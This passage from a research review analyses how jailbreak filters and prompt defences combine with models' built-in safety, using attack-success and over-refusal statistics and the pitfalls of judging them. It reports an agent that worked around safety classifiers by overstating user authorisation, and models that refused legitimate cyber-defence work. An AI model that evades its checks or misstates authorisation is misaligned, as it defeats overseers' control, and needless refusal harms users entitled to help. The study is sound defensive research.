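| Attack success, no filter | 60% | 5% |
| Attack success, with filter | 6% | 0.5% |
| Over-refusal, no filter | 1% | 10% |
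| Over-refusal, with filter | about 4% | 12.7% |

The filter cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 6% on the weak model and from 5% to 0.5% on the strong one. The weak model's drop is much larger, at 54 points against 4.5, but attacks on it still succeed twelve times as often. The strong model without the filter is even slightly safer than the weak model with it. The weak model keeps its advantage on harmless requests, so neither system is better on both measures.

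The filter's errors may be correlated with the model's. Plain harmful requests, which are easy for a filter to catch, can succeed against a weak model. Attacks that succeed against a strong model are more likely to be well disguised, and the disguise may also get them past the filter. If the filter misses half of the attacks that succeed against the strong model, attack success is 5% × 50% = 2.5%, five times the earlier estimate.

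The same filter could still miss only 10% of the attacks that beat the weak model. Of 1,000 attacks, 600 would beat the weak model, and the filter would miss 60 of those. If the 50 attacks that beat the strong model are among the 600, the 60 misses could include 25 of them, or half. A miss rate measured around a weak model can therefore be much too low for a strong one.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an extreme example to show why shared failures matter. If ten protections each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would be useless. The paper compares seven ways of aligning AI systems and tentatively concludes that those built on the standard training process share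 most of their weaknesses. Its analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover filters.

By the same reasoning, a guard and its main model may not be independent if they come from the same model family, learned from similar data or judge the same text. For example, the filters in the Constitutional Classifiers prototype were fine-tuned copies of the model they guarded. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining them worked better. All of these detectors learned from similar conversations, so this is evidence that the type of detector matters as well as the data.

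Starting from a safety-trained model can make a filter worse. Sharma and colleagues got their best filters by starting from a base model. They suspect that safety training gives a model a broad definition of harm, which might cover all talk of explosives, for example, and that this conflicts with the narrower definition in the constitution.

Real results for a weaker filter show how much the main model can contribute. *SoK* (2025) tests filters and other defences on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, and reports separately how many attacks passed the defence and how many succeeded. When Meta's Llama Guard checked requests to Llama 3, an average of 70% of attacks passed the guard but only 23% succeeded, so Llama 3 itself stopped about two thirds of the attacks that reached it. The guard would let the same prompts through to any model, so if a model had answered all of them harmfully, about 70% of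 attacks would have succeeded.

Some attacks got past only the guard, while others got past both the guard and the model's own safety training. One kind of attack passed the guard 95% of the time but succeeded only 4% of the time. Another always passed the guard and succeeded 91% of the time. An average over several attacks can't show whether one layer would stop the most important attack if the other missed it.

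Wong and colleagues also put the same outside check around two models, Llama 3.1 and Dolphin. They give no over-refusal figures, so their results can't show whether the check made the models' built-in safety irrelevant.

### Refusals that a filter cannot undo

In the formula for over-refusal, the total can't fall below r, the main model's own refusal rate, even if b is zero. This limit applies to any filter that only blocks, so putting a very accurate filter around an overcautious model still leaves the system overcautious.

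Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured this cost in a field where harmless work often sounds dangerous. At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers analysed 2,390 requests for help with that defence, all of them legitimate, and the answers of three models from 2024. Overall, 12.2% of requests met with a refusal. The rate varied widely by task:

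| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. A filter that wrongly blocked 3% of the remaining requests would raise the 43.8% refusal rate for the first task to about 45.5%, and a perfect filter would leave it unchanged. The study included no harmful requests, so it can't show whether Claude's extra refusals came with better protection. It also counted vague answers and deflections as refusals, so *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) overstates how often a model flatly said no when it summarises the 12.2% as outright refusals.

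Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues call such words the dominant predictor of refusal, but these rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained them, and that those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Most refusals must have had another cause. Results from the paper's own statistical models support this, since keywords and claims of authorisation together predicted refusals barely better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole request predicted them well.

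Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help either. Models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave the statement out, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the second time. The highest refusal rate in the study was 50%, for requests with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, but there were only about ten such requests.

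A strong filter could reduce these refusals indirectly, by making the developer confident enough to train the main model to refuse less. The attacks that the filter misses would then matter more, because the main model would stop fewer of them.

### Testing a model and testing a system

Given these results, it is important to know whether a test covers a model alone or the whole system that users meet. Developers now sometimes release the same model with different filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas and is available only to people and organisations vetted by Anthropic.

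Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets. Each section of the card names the version tested. The standard tests with harmful requests used Mythos 5.1. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Even a test without filters may therefore measure the effect of a system prompt as well as built-in safety, as with Llama 2's default prompt.

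The word "safeguards" can also mean different things in one document. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one place and none in another. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version from training that has no safeguards of any kind. A model without filters can still have extensive safety training, so "undefended" results for Mythos 5.1 and for a helpful-only model would measure different things.

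Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's filters to keep blocking some harmless or borderline cybersecurity requests because it chose a wide safety margin. The filters raise fewer false alarms than those of the previous model, Fable 5, did at launch. A false alarm does not always lead to a refusal. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from deeplearning.ai, Fable 5 could either refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A harmless request that was passed on might get a weaker answer, which would not show up in a count of refusals. If a harmful request was passed on, the built-in safety training of Opus 4.8 would apply instead of Fable's.

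Some faults appear only when the model and filter are tested together. During the 2025 tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filter flagged the harmful answers one tester obtained, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through before the system stopped. As a result, the tester seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

An agent can also interfere with its own filter. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a related problem made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. But the calculation for stacked layers assumes that the model does not affect the filter's error rate, which is false for an agent that looks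 for ways around its filter.

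## Comparing defences across model families

Anyone choosing a defence for their own model can usually consult only results from other models. The table below compares the main cases. "Weaker" and "stronger" refer to built-in safety, and each pair of figures gives the percentage without the defence, then with it.

| Defence and source | What it needs from the model | Result on a weaker model | Result on a stronger model |
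|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility reminder (Long and colleagues) | A habit of refusing that an instruction can trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B: harmful queries blocked 6 → 12, harmless answered 98 → 96 | No real answers collected |
| Safety system prompt (Röttger and colleagues) | The same | Mistral 7B: unsafe questions refused 23.5 → 87.5, safe ones 0.8 → 9.6 | Llama 2: unsafe questions refused 97.5 → 99.5, safe ones 14 → 38 |
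| SafeDecoding (Shen and colleagues) | Token probabilities and a good expert with the same vocabulary | Vicuna: PAIR success 76 → 4, useful answers 79 → 50 | Qwen3: PAIR success 26 → 16, useful answers 60 → 50 |
| Self-examination (Goren and colleagues) | Sound judgement of its own answers | Qwen2.5-0.5B: attack success 60 → 21, harmless refused 0 → 47 | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success 17 → 11, harmless refused 2 → 47 |
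| Refusal-direction detector (Goren and colleagues) | A clear refusal signal in its activations | Qwen2.5-0.5B: attack success 60 → 60 | Llama-3.2-1B: 20 → 4; Llama-3.1-8B: 17 → 15 |
| RAG-Pref (Halloran) | The ability to follow retrieved examples | Llama-3.2-1B as released: attacks refused 15 → 28 | The same model after SafeDPO: 40 → 88 |
| Input and output filters (Sharma and colleagues) | Nothing, in principle | Helpful-only model: no result with filters | Safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet: attack success 14 → 0.5 |

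The safety prompt blocked far more on the weaker model, while RAG-Pref added more on the stronger one. The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different requests, attacks and judges. Even within a row, which model gained more can depend on how the gain is measured.

### Points, proportions and thresholds

The next table expresses each change in Shen and colleagues' self-reminder results in three ways. The last column uses the threshold picture from the LLaVA-1.5 section, in which a defence moves a model's refusal scores by some number of standard deviations.

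| Attack | Model | Attack success | Drop in points | Relative cut | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 76 → 36 | 40 | 53% | 1.1 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 | 10 → 6 | 4 | 40% | 0.3 |
| PAIR | Qwen3 | 26 → 14 | 12 | 46% | 0.4 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 86 → 70 | 16 | 19% | 0.6 |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3.1 | 8 → 14 | −6 | −75% | −0.3 |
| AutoDAN | Qwen3 | 6 → 4 | 2 | 33% | 0.2 |

Under PAIR, the reminder lowered the attack success rate by ten times as many percentage points on Vicuna as on Llama 3.1, but the relative reductions were similar on all three models. Depending on the measure, one could accurately report either that the reminder works best on weakly aligned models or that it works about equally well on all of them. Under AutoDAN, the relative reductions also differ between models, so there is no general rule that a reminder stops about half of otherwise successful attacks.

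The drop in points gives the number of harmful answers prevented per hundred attacks, which matters most to whoever runs the model. The relative cut gives the share of the original harmful answers that the defence removed. The shift is meant to measure how strongly the defence acts on the model, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Publishing both raw rates lets readers calculate all three measures.

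Shang and Wei (2025), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, use the relative cut and call it protection effectiveness:

PE = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ is the attack success rate without the defence and A₁ the rate with it. PE cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and it is undefined when A₀ is zero. SafeDecoding raised the success rate of ten-token prefilling on Qwen3 from 2.7% to 11.8%, which gives a PE of −3.3. Lowering PAIR's success rate on Vicuna by nine points from 76% would give a PE of only +0.12. When PE is averaged over models, a small change in attack success on the strongest model can therefore outweigh a large one on the weakest.

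Shang and Wei tested three defences on ten models from the Llama, Mistral and GPT families, with four attacks and 500 samples per attack. The defences were an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, Llama Guard 3, and SmoothLLM, which makes several altered copies of a prompt and compares the answers. Llama 2 resisted all four attacks better than Llama 3.1 of similar size, so newer models were not reliably safer.

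They also compared small and large versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 under each attack, making eight comparisons. Llama Guard had a higher PE on the larger model in all eight, and the safety instruction did in six. If size made no difference and the comparisons were independent, six or more out of eight would happen about one time in seven, so the instruction result is weak evidence that size matters. The Llama Guard result is harder to dismiss, and it is surprising because Llama Guard is a separate filter. Larger models may write clearer harmful answers, which a guard detects more easily.

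Combining defences protected Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B better than using one alone. But Shang and Wei did not test the combinations on harmless requests, so their results don't show whether the combinations also blocked those, as captioning with a reminder did on LLaVA-1.5.

### When there is little left to block

A low attack success rate with a defence in place is not evidence that the defence worked. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GCG never succeeded on Llama 3.1, with or without a self-reminder.

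A ceiling effect can also make it hard to detect a defence that makes a model less safe. Suppose a strong model's refusal scores for harmful requests are normally distributed, with an average three standard deviations above its refusal threshold. Attacks then succeed 0.13% of the time. A defence that raises the scores by half a standard deviation cuts this to 0.02%, and one that lowers them by the same amount increases it to 0.6%. In a test with 50 prompts, all three versions would most likely show a 0% success rate. On a model where attacks start at 50%, the same two changes would give 31% and 69%, which would be much easier to detect.

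The remedy is to use attacks that succeed fairly often on the undefended model, and to check that they still do. Goren and colleagues used PAIR and AutoDAN prompts that had jailbroken Llama-3.1-8B in an earlier paper. When they tested that model without a defence, the PAIR prompts succeeded 14% of the time and the AutoDAN prompts never did. Without that test, any defence would have seemed to stop AutoDAN completely.

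### How many prompts a comparison needs

Shen and colleagues probably used only 50 prompts each for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. On Qwen3 under PAIR, self-examination let through 8% of prompts and SafeDecoding 16%. At that sample size, the twofold difference is between four prompts and eight.

A standard formula gives the number of prompts n that each condition needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

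Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and z₂ the chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For rates of 8% and 16%:

1. A 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction gives z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power gives z₂ = 0.84. Their sum squared is 7.84.
2. The middle term is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.208.
3. The difference squared is 0.08² = 0.0064.
4. The result is 7.84 × 0.208 / 0.0064 ≈ 255, or roughly 260 prompts per condition with a small margin.

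An experiment with 50 prompts has only about a 24% chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 16%.

The formula assumes that each condition gets its own prompts. Running both defences on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because only prompts with different outcomes then count towards the comparison. About 100 prompts are enough if every attack that beats self-examination also beats SafeDecoding, but about 260 are still needed if the two defences fail independently. Others can do this calculation if a paper publishes the result for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts on which the two defences had different outcomes.

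Comparing model families requires even more data, because it means comparing one drop with another. Distinguishing Qwen3's 12-point drop under PAIR from Llama 3.1's 4-point drop requires precise estimates of all four rates, which takes about 560 prompts per condition by the same method. With 50 prompts, those two drops are statistically indistinguishable, but the larger gap between Vicuna's 40-point drop and Qwen3's 12-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

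The usual textbook confidence interval is unsuitable for attack success rates close to 0% or 100%. When no attack succeeds, it has zero width, which would imply perfect certainty. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for this reason. For zero successes in n attempts, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), so zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

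Published rules of thumb can understate uncertainty. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that with 200 cases the average 95% interval is 6.2 points wide, narrow enough to distinguish attacks whose success rates differ by more than 10 points. For yes-or-no results, that width corresponds to a success rate of about 5%. At a rate of 50%, the interval would be about 14 points wide.

### Errors made by the judge

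More prompts don't help if the judge counts the wrong answers. Let a be the true attack success rate, s the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f the share of other answers it wrongly counts as harmful. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s · a + f · (1 − a)

Suppose s is 90% and f is 6%. The true rates in this table are invented:

| Model | True rate | Measured rate | True relative cut | Measured relative cut |
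|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% → 3% | 56.4% → 8.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Strong | 3% → 1% | 8.5% → 6.8% | 67% | 20% |

The same judge slightly understates the defence's effect on the weak model and hides most of it on the strong one, where false alarms outnumber successful attacks. A judge's errors can therefore produce an apparent difference between model families. In practice, f also varies between models, because a flat refusal is easier to classify than a vague or partly compliant answer.

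*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges against human labels on two datasets. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses, caught about 90% of harmful answers, and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. Among 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, people counted 73 successful attacks. The judge's published scores imply that it counted about 85, about 30 of them wrongly.

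The total was only slightly too high because the judge's misses partly cancelled its false alarms. Such a judge could give a plausible average and still misjudge a particular defence. One of the two datasets came from the developers of JADES, but JADES also did best on the other. Mu did not rerun any comparison of defences, so the study shows how often judges err but not how often their errors change a ranking.

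*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives more direct evidence about attack rankings. Changing the evaluation procedure moved the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. When the researchers repeated harmful requests several times without changing them, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, Qwen3 as the judge gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave 42%.

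Shang and Wei checked judges against 2,000 responses they had labelled by hand. GPT-4o-mini caught 86% of the harmful responses, while Llama Guard 3 caught 59%. Llama Guard was also one of their defences, so its result gives a rough idea of how much it would miss as a filter on answers.

### Useless answers that look safe

A model can fail to help an attacker by refusing, or by trying and writing nonsense. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the second case. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

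They built a judge that scores each answer for usefulness as well as refusal:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. On 1,361 responses labelled by people, this judge's scores were on average 0.01 too high. Scoring by matching refusal phrases gave results 0.48 too high, almost half the scale, because that method counts anything other than a refusal as a success.

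The formula is sensible for measuring how much help an attacker gets today, but it can mislead when used to compare built-in safety. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no usable content. A small, permissive model may therefore look as safe as a strongly aligned one, but it would no longer do so if it became more capable. A defence can also lower the score by making all answers worse. SafeDecoding made models worse at school maths, so part of its effect on attacks could come from poorer answers.

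Souly and colleagues tried to isolate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's ability by applying 37 of them to a Dolphin version of Mixtral, retrained to remove its safety behaviour. This model answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak can affect only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that most often avoided refusals on aligned models tended to lower that quality, as well as GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. However, the researchers measured refusals here by checking answers for typical refusal phrases. A jailbreak that turns answers into nonsense would avoid those phrases, which may have strengthened the pattern.

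Reporting the shares of refusals, useless answers and useful harmful answers separately would avoid the problem. A shift from useful harmful answers to refusals suggests that a defence is working as intended, while a shift to useless answers suggests that it is damaging the model.

### What one average hides

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured how much seven defences reduced the usefulness of seven models. They used 570 multiple-choice questions, harmful requests under six kinds of jailbreak, and 500 harmless requests that look harmful. This table shows the self-reminder's results, with attack success averaged over the six jailbreaks.

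| Model | Attack success | Harmless-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 72 → 62 | 5 → 10 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 66 → 47 | 7 → 22 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 56 → 36 | 11 → 38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 → 16 | 8 → 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34 → 11 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 → 2 | 46 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 → 0.5 | 19 → 76 |

The reminder helped the two GPT models most, which had middling attack success rates without it. On Llama 3, it prevented fewer than two successful attacks per hundred and raised the refusal rate for harmless-looking requests from 19% to 76%. The refusal figures are probably somewhat high, because Mai and colleagues counted partly compliant answers as refusals and half of the requests were labelled "controversial" in their original source. Those choices apply equally with and without the reminder, so they can't explain the increase.

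Another defence puts examples of refused harmful requests in the prompt. With it, Llama 2 refused 91% of the harmless-looking requests, and Mai and colleagues found that it was often refusing the example instead of the user's request. The self-reminder is a better choice for Llama 2, but the examples work better on GPT-4, where both methods lowered attack success to 11% and the examples caused fewer refusals (13% against 22%).

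Mai and colleagues combine their three measures into a single score, the USEIndex:

USEIndex = ∛(accuracy × (1 − attack success) × (1 − over-refusal))

The overall score combines measures that have each been averaged over models. The self-reminder lowers this score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. When the score is calculated separately for each model, the self-reminder raises it from 0.77 to 0.83 on GPT-4 and lowers it from 0.81 to 0.53 on Llama 3.

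The defences' averages also cover different models. SafeUnlearn, a fine-tuning method, has the highest published score (0.65), and CST, another fine-tuning method, has the lowest (0.31). But Mai and colleagues tested SafeUnlearn only on Vicuna and Mistral v0.2, and CST only on Llama 3. SafeUnlearn raised its models' average score from about 0.49 without a defence to 0.65, while CST lowered Llama 3's score from 0.81 to 0.31. Comparing both with the published baseline of 0.63 shrinks SafeUnlearn's gain to 0.02 and CST's loss to 0.32. Part of SafeUnlearn's gain came from teaching Mistral to answer in the required format, which is unrelated to safety.

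### A protocol for comparing defences

A comparison that avoids these problems would follow six rules:

1. Test every model without the defence, using the same requests, judge, system prompt and input format as in the defended test. A default safety prompt counts as a defence.
2. Choose models that differ in refusal tendency and in separation. A set that runs only from "weak" to "strong" mixes up the two.
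3. Compare defences at the same rate of over-refusal. Researchers can adjust each defence until it makes the model refuse, say, 10% of a fixed set of harmless requests, and then compare attack success. Where a defence has no adjustable strength, they can try milder and stricter wordings.
4. Disclose any tuning for each model. Mai and colleagues note that one of their defences, a specially optimised addition to the prompt, works less well on models it was not tuned for. AlignTree chooses a separate threshold for every model. Either approach is fair if every defence gets the same opportunity.
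5. Renew the attacks against the defended system. Prompts that an attacker developed against the bare model show only how the defence handles someone who doesn't know it is there.
6. Publish results for each model, with the number of prompts, both raw rates, margins of error and the judge's error rates on a hand-labelled sample.

The fifth rule also covers the attack's settings and the number of attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report how success varies across an attack's settings, because one configuration can badly misrepresent the threat. The choice of attack matters too. Souly and colleagues found that the best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on GPT-4o, but an attacker who picked the best jailbreak for each request would score 0.95. Repeating a request also helps attackers. If each attempt has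 an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%.

### A cheaper version

The obvious objection to the full protocol is that few academic groups could afford to run it for every new defence. Shang and Wei point out that the number of tests is the product of the numbers of models, attacks, defences and samples. Their study took 192 experiments of 500 samples each, or 96,000 responses, and it didn't include harmless requests or renewed attacks.

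A smaller version could use four models, one for each combination of low or high refusal and good or poor separation. Each model would receive 260 harmful prompts across several attacks and 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. Researchers would run every prompt without the defence, with it at its published strength, and with it at a milder strength. That makes 4 × 3 × 510 = 6,120 responses, about 6% of Shang and Wei's total. They would then redo one attack against the defended system on 50 requests per model, which is enough to reveal a collapse of the defence but not a small weakness.

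This version could usually distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 16% on a single model. If two models' drops differed by less than about 12 to 17 points, depending on the rates, it would miss the difference unless using the same prompts in every condition improved the precision. The milder setting would match over-refusal only roughly.

Grading need not cost much. Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on their 313 requests with GPT-4o-mini in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Larger models cost more, and searching for new attacks takes many more queries than reusing old ones. Harmless requests cost the least because they need no attack, so it makes sense to run them first. On Llama 3, running 500 of them with and without the self-reminder was enough to show that refusals rose from 19% to 76%.
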